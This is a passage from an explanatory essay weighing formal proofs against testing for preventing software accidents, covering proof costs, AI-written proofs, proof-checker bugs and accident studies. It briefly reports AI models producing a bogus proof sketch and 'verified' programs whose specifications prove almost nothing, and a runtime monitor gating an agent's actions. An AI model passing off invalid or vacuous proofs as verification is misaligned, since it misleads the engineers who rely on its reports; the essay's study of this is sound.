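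But ordinary engineering caught the missing balance assumption, which crashed a single test computer long before the public launch. Category Labs says proving the code equivalent to the design would also have caught it, which is probably right, but the engineers hadn't done that proof yet. Testing might have caught the other flaws too. The engineers call the first of those simple and think a careful review or a test might have found it.

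The trials with AI reviewers are too few to rank the methods. Claude missed the sender-only check but found another, perhaps subtler, bug in the same document. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the reserve-size fault as a reviewer but found it when attempting a proof. The later Opus 4.8 found the fault as a reviewer, but it may have seen the earlier proofs in training.

A formal specification was often enough to find a fault without a proof. Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the missing balance assumption in the code. When the engineers gave it a specification of the function, it first produced a bogus proof sketch, then found the bug as soon as they asked for a counterexample. The engineers add that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, although they can find a counterexample immediately if asked.

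Category Labs also mentions a way to estimate how many bugs two methods have both missed. Biologists use it to count frogs by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many frogs in the next catch have marks. If one method finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Suppose review finds 20 bugs and proof finds 15, with five in common. The estimated total is 60 bugs, 30 of which both methods missed. The formula assumes the methods find bugs independently. If easy bugs tend to appear on both lists, the real total is higher than the estimate.

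### Signal's code and two old bugs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people worked with one AI agent to write the specifications while other agents searched for proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The proofs apply to unmodified Signal code, compiled for a common family of ARM processors.

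The properties include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that conversations become secure again after such a theft. Such proofs generally rest on assumptions about the underlying cryptography, such as that an attacker can't solve certain mathematical problems. The proofs also cover a small program built around one-to-one conversations rather than all of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

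To test the system, the researchers put two previously repaired bugs back into a separate copy of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the system produced a machine-checked proof that each version was insecure, which confirms that the specification was strong enough to exclude both bugs. Two bugs are too few to estimate how many others the method would miss, and the test doesn't show whether a fuzzer would have found these two.

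People could use code with such a bug every day without being harmed. If Signal failed to delete an old key, messages would still arrive normally, and the mistake would matter only if somebody stole the key. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would not detect it. Proof is valuable here because the failure is invisible, but the harm requires an attacker, so the Signal result supports using proofs for security more than for preventing accidents.

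### A one-in-a-trillion input

Some bugs survive testing because only about one input in a trillion triggers them. Whether they matter depends on how many inputs the software handles.

| Software | Inputs a day | How often the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's agent | 10,000 | once in 274,000 years |
| A busy website | 10 million | once in 274 years |
| A library on a billion phones, used 100 times a day on each | 100 billion | every 10 days |
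| AWS's authorization engine | 86 trillion | every 17 minutes |

The retailer can ignore the fault, but AWS can't if the fault lets a stranger read a customer's data. The phone library is harder to judge. A given phone would hit the fault once in 27 million years, and if the fault only restarts a photo app, hardly anyone would pay to prevent it. If it sends a private photo to the wrong person, it would harm about 36 people a year, and neither they nor the library's maintainers would easily find out why.

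Testing can sometimes rule out a fault this rare. By the 3/n bound, it would take three trillion inputs without a failure. At 1,000 inputs a second, one machine would need 95 years, but 10,000 machines would finish in three and a half days. At five cents per machine-hour, the run would cost about $42,000. The result would apply only to the version tested and to inputs distributed like those in the test. A proof doesn't require the long run or depend on the input distribution, so the remaining comparison is price.

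### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the usual example of how expensive proofs used to be. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it has 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs run to about 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If a person-year costs $200,000, the proofs cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C.

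CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates C correctly, needed less proof for its size. Donaldson gives about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for the correctness proof, a ratio of more than five to one. He also cites a study suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. A specification twice as long would then need a proof four times as long, which helps explain why people have proved kernels and compilers correct but not whole office programs.

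At these prices, Omohundro's point about fixing errors later makes sense, because few companies would spend millions to prevent a bug they could fix for a few thousand dollars.

### What proofs cost in 2026

AI has changed the work that formal proof requires, mainly by replacing the people who wrote the proofs. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that proof scripts suit language models unusually well because the checker rejects every invalid attempt and the model can try again.

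The number of lines is no longer a good measure of effort. OpenNET reports that Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, far more than a person would have written. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the Signal proofs, mentions more than three million lines, while the technical report gives about 6.5 million. The difference hardly matters, because nobody needs to read most of them.

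Token costs give a more useful rough estimate. If a line of proof takes 15 tokens and a million output tokens cost $25, writing out the 600,000 lines for one program would cost $225, and all 180 million lines would cost $67,500. The real bill must be higher, because agents also write failed attempts and reread their work. If they used 100 tokens for every one they kept, the cost would be $22,500 per program and $6.75 million for the whole project.

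Even the higher figure is only $1.25 per machine instruction, or $12.50 per line of C if each line becomes ten instructions, compared with $460 per line for seL4. But the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's show only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory. A fair comparison would need a 2026 proof of a whole kernel's behaviour.

There are also reasons to be careful with the headline numbers. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes Theorem as a formal methods company, and Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, so both benefit if customers think proofs are affordable. Their interest can't make an invalid proof pass Rocq's checker, but it could influence which libraries they tried and which costs they counted. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for entry points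 it could not prove, so the 239 successes came from a larger number of attempts. Anthropic is publishing the proofs only for code that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

People still have to do part of the work. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a processor model that Chaudhuri and colleagues ask readers to trust. One expert reading them carefully, at 200 lines an hour, would need more than three working weeks. Other projects can reuse the processor model, but each program needs its own specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved from proofs to specifications and models.

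Bug reports are easier to check than proofs. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that anyone can run the input in a bug report, whereas a mistake in a definition can undermine a whole proof. He is optimistic about formal verification, but he wants people to say which property they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A manager comparing prices also needs to know which property was proved, because a cheap proof of a trivial property is worth little.

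### Keeping a proof up to date

When software changes, a proof about the old version doesn't automatically cover the new one. Re-verifying the seL4 kernel after its team added a feature called reply capabilities took about a person-year, according to Donaldson. He quotes critics who predicted in 1979 that maintenance would defeat formal verification, because they saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

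Even a change that doesn't affect a program's behaviour can break its proof. Tools such as Dafny, which AWS used for its authorization engine, rely on an automatic solver for much of the work. Renaming a variable or reordering statements can make the solver run out of time on a proof it had completed before. Donaldson notes that the engine's developers found that this problem grew with the amount of code until it delayed releases. A new compiler can similarly break proofs about compiled code, because it can produce different instructions from the same source code.

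AI also reduces the work of repairing proofs. When the Monad engineers wanted to let users change the size of their reserve, OpenAI's Codex agent revised the old model and proved the fee property again with very little help. The original proof took a person four weeks in July 2025. Category Labs thinks agents could now do more than 95 percent of that proof, leaving less than a week of human work. But this proof was about a design, and a proof about code would probably need repair more often.

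For code that changes often, repairing the proof can cost more than writing it. Suppose the first proof costs $22,500 and each repair costs a tenth of that. Repairs would cost $9,000 a year for a library that changes four times a year, and about $117,000 a year for a program that changes every week. Proofs would also delay the weekly program's changes. Category Labs reports that agents often take days to complete a proof, whereas a test suite may finish in minutes.

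Waiting for a proof can itself be dangerous. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file in 78 minutes. If the replacement had first needed a proof that took two days, customers would have gone on receiving the faulty file, unless the company could restore an older version that had already been proved. A company that requires a proof before each release therefore needs to keep the last proved version ready to restore.

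A gate on an agent's actions needs a new proof for every action, so its cost grows with the number of actions, unlike the cost of a proof about code. At $25 per million tokens, a routine proof of 2,000 tokens costs the retailer five cents, or $500 a day for 10,000 changes, which is much less than twenty reviewers would cost. If the average proof takes 200,000 tokens, the bill rises to $50,000 a day. In either case, it would be cheaper to prove once that a short runtime monitor enforces the rules, provided the monitor can check everything it needs to while the agent works.

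### When a proof costs less than more testing

Under the same assumptions, testing is cheaper than proof for showing that a program doesn't crash, unless the required failure rate is extremely low. A machine that tries 1,000 inputs a second needs 50 minutes to demonstrate a failure rate below one in a million, at a cost of about four cents. The cost of testing grows in proportion to the reliability required, while the cost of the proof stays the same. Testing reaches $225, the lower estimate for the proof, at a failure rate of about one in 5 billion, and $22,500 at about one in 540 billion.

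| Failure rate to rule out | Cost of clean tests at 1,000 a second | Cost at one second per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 cents | $42 |
| 1 in a billion | $42 | $42,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | $42,000 | $42 million |

For slower programs, proof becomes competitive with testing at much less strict reliability targets. If each test takes a second, even the $22,500 proof costs less than the testing needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion. But programs that take a second per input are often larger, so their proofs would probably cost more.

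These prices weaken the old argument that testing is enough because proof is unaffordable. For short, stable code with an obvious property to prove, such as a library that must never crash on a damaged file, a proof may cost less than paying engineers to investigate one serious bug. There is still a good case for relying on testing where a failure once in a billion inputs would do little harm, or where the program changes every day.

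Much of the benefit for accident prevention may come from the cheaper steps before a finished proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalize one of its software packages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They add that engineers can use a formal model as a reference for fuzzing, as Cedar's developers do. The retailer could write down its refund rules precisely, have an AI model look for a request that breaks them, and run that request as a test. It would pay for a complete proof only where one wrong refund would cost more than the proof.

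## How do systems with proofs still fail?

Even a complete proof of the retailer's refund rules would leave ways for a refund to go wrong. Anything in the proof's trusted base can be wrong, so a fault can enter in four places:

- The specification can be wrong or incomplete. The rules might limit the amount of a refund without requiring that it go to the right customer.
- An assumption about the surroundings can be false. The proof might assume that the payment service carries out each request once, while the real service repeats a request after a delay.
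- Software that the proof takes on trust, such as a compiler or a language's runtime, can have a bug.
- The proof checker can accept an invalid proof.

Researchers have found real faults in all four places, mostly by testing.

### A proved compression library

Ten AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is a round-trip property for any data under one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had Claude look for bugs in the library in April 2026. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, in case seeing that the code was proved correct made Claude give up early.

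Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours. It also built versions with sanitizers and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib, the standard compression library. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found two bugs. A 156-byte ZIP archive with a false size in its header can trigger either bug.

The smaller bug is a denial of service, a way to make the program stop working. When the header gave the archive's size as several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares that size with the size of the file. An attacker could send such an archive, but a damaged download could also cause the crash, because one wrong bit in the size field can turn kilobytes into terabytes. The proofs didn't prevent this because the module that reads archives had no theorems.

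The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It keeps sizes as 64-bit numbers, which go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again at zero. If the file's header gives a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program then copies the file's contents past the end of that space. This is a heap overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. No proof about lean-zip could have exposed the bug, because every such proof assumes that the runtime works.

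Only the 24 largest sizes cause the overflow, so a random value in that field would trigger it about once in 770 quadrillion tries. The bug therefore mattered for security but hardly at all for accidents. Lean's developers fixed it the same month. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) reports that an oversized request now ends in an out-of-memory error.

Claude found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip itself. The proofs are only part of the reason. Nobody had proved anything about the archive module, yet it had no memory errors of its own either, presumably because Lean prevents most such errors in any program. The proofs add a guarantee that decompression returns the right data, which a fuzzer that watches for crashes doesn't check.

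### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps data on several computers, which have to stay in agreement even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The protocols, or rules, they follow to do this are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and tested it with a fuzzer that interfered with the network and the disk.

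| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk, with its libraries and runtime | 11 | A server mistakes part of a request for the whole and crashes |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing requires the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool counts a crashed prover as a success |

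Chapar could fail because its proof assumed a reliable network, while its servers exchanged updates by UDP, a simple method of sending data that can lose or duplicate messages. If an update was lost, the receiving server never got it and might also hold back later updates that depended on it. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers correctly replied that the proved guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes, but users would still have read stale data when the network lost or duplicated messages.

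Lost or duplicated messages, crashes, system errors and slow machines can trigger nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code, so a system with a proof can still fail by accident, without an attack. In Verdi, for example, a server cleared its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose both.

One failure occurred even in code generated from a proof. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list the requests that the first had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for each entry until it ran out of memory for such calls. The proof showed only that the function would return the right list on a computer with unlimited memory.

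The specification bug in IronFleet did no immediate harm because the code recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, though the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness left the handling of repeated requests to the application. But a programmer who built a payment system on IronFleet might well have assumed that it was guaranteed to carry out each request only once.

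Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none in the systems with proofs. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year in four widely used distributed systems without proofs. The proofs had apparently prevented bugs in the protocols, the part that programmers find hardest.

But those 12 bugs were only about 2 percent of the 555 in the sample. Most of the others were in data storage and management tools, which the research prototypes mostly lacked. Proving only the protocol would have prevented few of the reported bugs, though perhaps some of the worst. IronFleet, which left the least code unproved, had no bugs in its connecting code, so extending the proofs to more code seems to help.

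Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods for the same money. The objection is fair, but it can't be resolved from the study, because the four systems without proofs also had many more features and users, so their bug counts aren't directly comparable with those of the verified systems.

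### Random programs for eleven compilers

Compilers allow a fairer comparison because testers can give them all the same programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, as Donaldson's group did with compilers for graphics chips.

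Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into a wrong one without warning. Unlike the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, no two unrelated compilers produced the same wrong output in their tests. Most of the bugs were in the code that works on a compiler's internal representation of a program, and they suspect the wrong outputs differed because these representations vary so much between compilers.

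One of the 11 was CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof. Its first wrong result came from a program that checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unproved front end, which prepares a program for the proved part. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover part of the front end.

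Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of a processor left out a limit. One of the processor's instructions stores a distance in memory in 16 bits, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Because the model didn't include this limit, CompCert could generate the instruction with the value −44,432 without violating its proof. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so nobody received a wrong program.

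Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle section of every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose middle section had been proved correct. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler that had not produced a wrong program in Csmith's tests. The commercial compilers had each failed within a few hours. This is probably the best evidence that proofs prevent ordinary programming errors.

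### False theorems that Lean accepted

Proof checkers can accept invalid proofs. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that the proof checker Lean accepted. The disproof was invalid and depended on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final check on every proof.

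skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation. A proof can define new types of data, and the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Someone who put nonsense in that part could prove a contradiction, and in Lean's logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report with a short example.

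Independent checkers are supposed to guard against such bugs, but a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative to Lean's kernel, also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let the disproof through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. This is a common-mode failure, and it shows why a second checker should be written by people who didn't start from the first one's code.

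AI models have made such bugs easier to find. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released the fix on 22 July (Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026)). They released the fix for the bug behind the Collatz disproof six days later. That bug could also defeat comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs (Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026)). By 10 August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed five such bugs, including these two, and two of the five affected comparator. That release still accepted another false proof, which relied on different expressions having the same short numerical code (Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*).

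In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean lets users run a compiled program and treat its answer as part of a proof, so the proof also depends on the compiler being correct. When cutting a piece from a text at an enormous position, the compiled program returned the whole text, although Lean's logical definition gives an empty text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this mismatch to derive a contradiction and then the theorem. Lean's kernel wasn't at fault, and a user could have spotted the problem by having Lean list the proof's assumptions.

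Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions that people have found bugs like Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof checkers.

These kernel bugs probably matter less for accidents than they seem to, because an honest proof of the retailer's refund rules is very unlikely to contain the strange definitions needed to trigger them. A bug in IronFleet's build tool is more worrying. The tool stopped reading the prover's output after a summary that listed no errors, so it missed the later message that the prover had crashed. Incompatible files in the package made the prover crash every time, so the tool approved any program, even one that stated something false. A prover that ran out of memory could have had the same effect. A proof gate should therefore accept a program only when the checker reports success, and its builders should regularly test that it rejects false statements.

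### Proofs of very little

A valid proof can also be nearly worthless if the statement it proves is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI-written programs and separates three points of failure, called surfaces. At surface A, the verifier rejects the program. At surface B, the verifier accepts the program but proves something unconnected to the written specification. At surface C, the proof is linked to the specification, but the specification doesn't express what the user wanted.

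Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, the programmer states what the result must satisfy in an "ensures" clause. Without one, Dafny still checks that the program finishes and never reads outside the list, but it proves nothing about the answer. If the clause requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

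The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat an earlier method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. They used three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
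| Accepted programs with a clause that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The last row makes the proofs look slightly worse than they are, because a clause can state a useful requirement without referring to a separate specification. The row above it shows a more serious problem, since almost 95 percent of the "verified" programs on HumanEval included no claim about their results. The model may have copied the example in its instructions, which had no ensures clause and contained test cases that Dafny assumed instead of proving.

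Dafny accepted 1,625 programs on HumanEval, or 99.1 percent of all attempts. Of all attempts, 92.6 percent passed the basic tests and 77.4 percent passed a stricter set, so at least 355 of the accepted programs failed the stricter tests. A manager who knew only the acceptance rate would have expected far fewer failures.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. Emergence AI, the company behind VCG, advertises that its checks reject vacuous proofs (*VCG*). Vempaty and colleagues are more careful in the paper and say that the check can't detect a specification that is too weak.

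VCG was tested on two sets of problems in the programming language Rust. On the first set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests, and on the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some of the failures.

The specifications were often weak even when the programs were correct. For the second set, the researchers turned the specifications into small programs and checked whether these accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of the 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 had specifications that passed this and the related checks. In most of the other cases, the tests were better evidence than the proof that the program did what it was supposed to do.

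A specification can also be empty because it assumes something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI model had to translate the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model's version made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement never applies and a checker accepts a proof of it. The Airlock guards against a similar trick by requiring that the model of the world allow at least one outcome. Reviewers can make the same kind of check by asking for one example that satisfies all of a specification's assumptions.

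A formal model written by AI may also describe a different program from the one intended. Tolmach and Klaus report on a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a widely used distributed system, implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned roughly what the original Raft paper contains. The model passed every formal check but had little to do with etcd. On the benchmark, leading AI models scored almost 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

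Fonseca and colleagues think proofs work well because they add redundancy. A proved component can violate its proved property only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools. Suppose one refund routine in ten mishandles customers with two accounts, and one specification in twenty fails to rule that out. If the mistakes are independent, they occur together in one case in 200. But if the same AI model misread the request and then wrote both the code and the specification, the specification may allow the code's mistake. The proof would then add very little, just as a vote adds little when the agents voting share a misunderstanding.

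### Can a person check the claim?

Keles finds bug reports easier to check than proofs, partly because a bug report is a claim about one failing input, while a proof is a claim about every input. People used to trust the specifications of CompCert and seL4 partly because experts had staked their reputations on them, other researchers had reviewed them, and people had built further systems on them. Even so, CompCert and seL4 had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than experts can review in the same way.

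His comparison is a little unfair to proofs, because a bug report only has to show that a program is wrong. A proof is meant to show that the program is right, and the equivalent from testing is a long run without failures, which is also hard to check. The ZIP reader that rejects 10 million random files never fails, but those tests don't show whether it reads valid files correctly.

The best answer to Keles is that people can make the trusted parts small and reuse them. Proofs about compiled programs, such as those by Anthropic and Theorem, remove the compiler from the trusted base. They also replace separate models of many programming languages with one model of the processor, so a correction to that model benefits every later proof. Fonseca and colleagues found that the parts where the bugs occurred were typically only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Their testing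 toolkit, which concentrates on those parts, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Keles agrees that proofs about compiled code help, but points out that the models of the processor and of Linux are still large and need testing themselves. A smaller trusted base also doesn't supply a missing requirement. Even if the compiler had been removed from the trusted base, lean-zip's archive reader would still have had no theorem. Keles compares software to a car, where engineers can define precisely what the engine must do but have no formula for a good seat. Similarly, the retailer can define a correct invoice total but will struggle to define a helpful reply to a customer.

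Where a precise rule is possible, engineers can test whether the specification contains it by deliberately breaking the program. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and then reruns the verifier. In three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to disable the handling of repeated requests and still pass verification. Google DeepMind did something similar when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. The retailer could change its refund code to pay the wrong customer and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, engineers need to add a rule to the specification about who receives the money.

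## What causes real accidents, and which method would have stopped them?

The researchers who found faults in proved software were looking for them, and many of those faults had never harmed anyone. Accident studies start from the harm and trace its cause. In large data systems, most of the worst failures came from code that nobody had properly tested, while many of those in spacecraft and aircraft came from unwritten requirements.

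### Untested error handlers

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They drew the failures at random from severe problems that users had reported and developers had confirmed. They call 48 of the failures catastrophic because all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system.

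In 44 of these 48 failures, the first problem was minor, such as a network error. The software detected it, but faulty error-handling code then caused the serious damage. Only 25 percent of the other failures involved bad error handling.

| What was wrong with the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| It shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
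| It was unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way that running every line once would have exposed | 23% |
| It had a more complicated fault | 34% |
| Error handling wasn't the cause | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58 percent, the share that Yuan and colleagues think simple tests or code reviews could easily have prevented. In one case, HBase was splitting an oversized table. It had removed the old table's entry when an error stopped it from creating the new ones. The error handler only logged the error, so the data was lost. In another case, a programmer had left a "TODO" note where MapReduce should have cleaned up after a rare kind of restart. When that restart happened, jobs hung on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user had to log in to each machine to stop them.

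The researchers also built a tool that searches for the patterns in the first three rows. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine systems, and the developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. Using the tool and fixing what it found would have prevented more than 30 percent of the catastrophic failures.

A unit test, which runs one small part of a program, could reproduce 77 percent of the 198 failures. Unit tests might not have prevented that many, because a failure is much easier to reproduce once someone has explained it. The developers already used unit tests, and some also injected random errors. The 58 percent figure is better evidence for testing, because developers could have followed the recommended procedure, starting from each error handler and writing a test that makes it run, without knowing about any particular bug.

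The failures also suggest that a test generator should vary events and their order. None of the failures depended on particular values in a user's data, so feeding the systems random data would not have helped find them. 77 percent needed more than one event, such as a write followed by the loss of a machine, and the order usually mattered. At most three events were needed to trigger 90 percent of the failures. Nine types of event give 729 possible sequences of three, but the real number of cases is far larger because a write may have to reach a particular block of data at the right stage.

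An attempt to prove that HBase never loses data during a split would also have failed at the empty error handler, but a test finds that problem with less work. Proofs could add more for the complicated faults in the fifth row. In one of these, a client computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block it read from HDFS was corrupt. HDFS acted on the reports without checking its own copies, and marked good data as permanently lost for everyone. The rule that HDFS must never mark a block as lost while a good copy exists is easy to write, but trying to prove it would have exposed the fault only if the model allowed a client to send false reports.

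### Requirements that nobody wrote

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. Testers found these errors while putting each system together, before it went into service, so the errors might have caused accidents but did not.

In 52 percent of the Voyager errors and 47 percent of the Galileo errors, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The rest were omitted operations, wrong limits or conditions, and faulty interactions with other components. The faulty interactions came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. Most of the other errors happened because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors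 of this kind, the requirement was missing.

Lutz recommended writing formal specifications alongside the ordinary ones. But a programmer who doesn't know about a hardware quirk will leave it out of a formal specification too.

Eleven years later, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) examined problem reports from more recent spacecraft. Missing or incomplete requirements accounted for 46 of the 218 flight-software problems (21 percent) found while testing two Mars rovers, and 11 of the 44 critical flight-software problems (25 percent) on seven spacecraft already launched. These shares are lower than in the earlier study, but the categories differ, so they don't show that engineers had become better at writing requirements. In four of the 11 cases in flight, engineers needed a new requirement because hardware had failed or worn out. The other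 seven involved unusual events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft.

Tests can also reveal that people have misunderstood a requirement. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off, expecting it to reject them, but the unit carried them out when it next started. This behavior matched the specification, so a proof would have succeeded, but an operator could easily have made the same mistake during flight. Lutz and Mikulski advise engineers to treat such surprises as warnings, even when the software is correct.

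A newer and broader study, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, supports the emphasis on requirements. Her team classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about nine in ten of them in aerospace, and judged that additional code could have prevented 22 of them (40 percent). Only 10 were traditional programming mistakes. The software gave wrong output in 85 percent of the incidents and stopped or went silent in the rest, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed most of these faults.

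None of the incidents came from a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool, so removing the compiler from a proof's trusted base would not have prevented any of them. It does, however, remove a source of bugs that researchers have found in tests.

Prokop's team attributed 18 of the 55 incidents, about a third, to errors in the program's logic, with no code missing. A proof based on the requirements engineers already had is more likely to have prevented these incidents than the others. Most of the others involved missing code, wrong data, unexpected sensor readings or mistaken commands. For example, an Airbus A400M crashed on a test flight in 2015, killing four people, because software parameters were missing after installation. A proof about the program could have missed this problem by assuming that the parameters were there.

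The one-third figure is only a rough guide, because the team made its judgements in hindsight and included every incident for which it could find credible documents, which isn't a random sample. Proofs can also cover configuration data if the specification includes it. The contrast with the data systems still makes sense, because spacecraft engineers test heavily before launch, and testing is more likely to catch an empty error handler than a false belief that everyone on the project shares.

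### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has long argued that engineers can't establish safety by checking parts one at a time. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she studied five losses from the 1990s. In most software-related accidents she knew of, the components did what their specifications required, and the harm came from how they interacted. She calls these system accidents.

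The Mars Polar Lander is a clear example, although nobody knows for certain why it was lost. According to the most likely explanation, it went like this:

1. Sensors in the legs signalled when a leg touched the ground. They also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and engineers knew this.
2. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because otherwise the lander might tip over.
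3. The software's requirements didn't describe the false signals, so its designers made no allowance for them.
4. When the software began to use the sensor data, 40 metres above the ground, it treated the earlier signals as a landing and stopped the engines. The lander hit Mars at 22 metres per second, or about 80 kilometres an hour.

Engineers could have proved that the software stops the engines only after a touchdown signal. To prove that the engines never stop above the ground, they would have needed a model of the sensors. If that model had included the false signal, the proof would have failed and exposed the danger. Otherwise, the proof would have succeeded and the lander would still have crashed.

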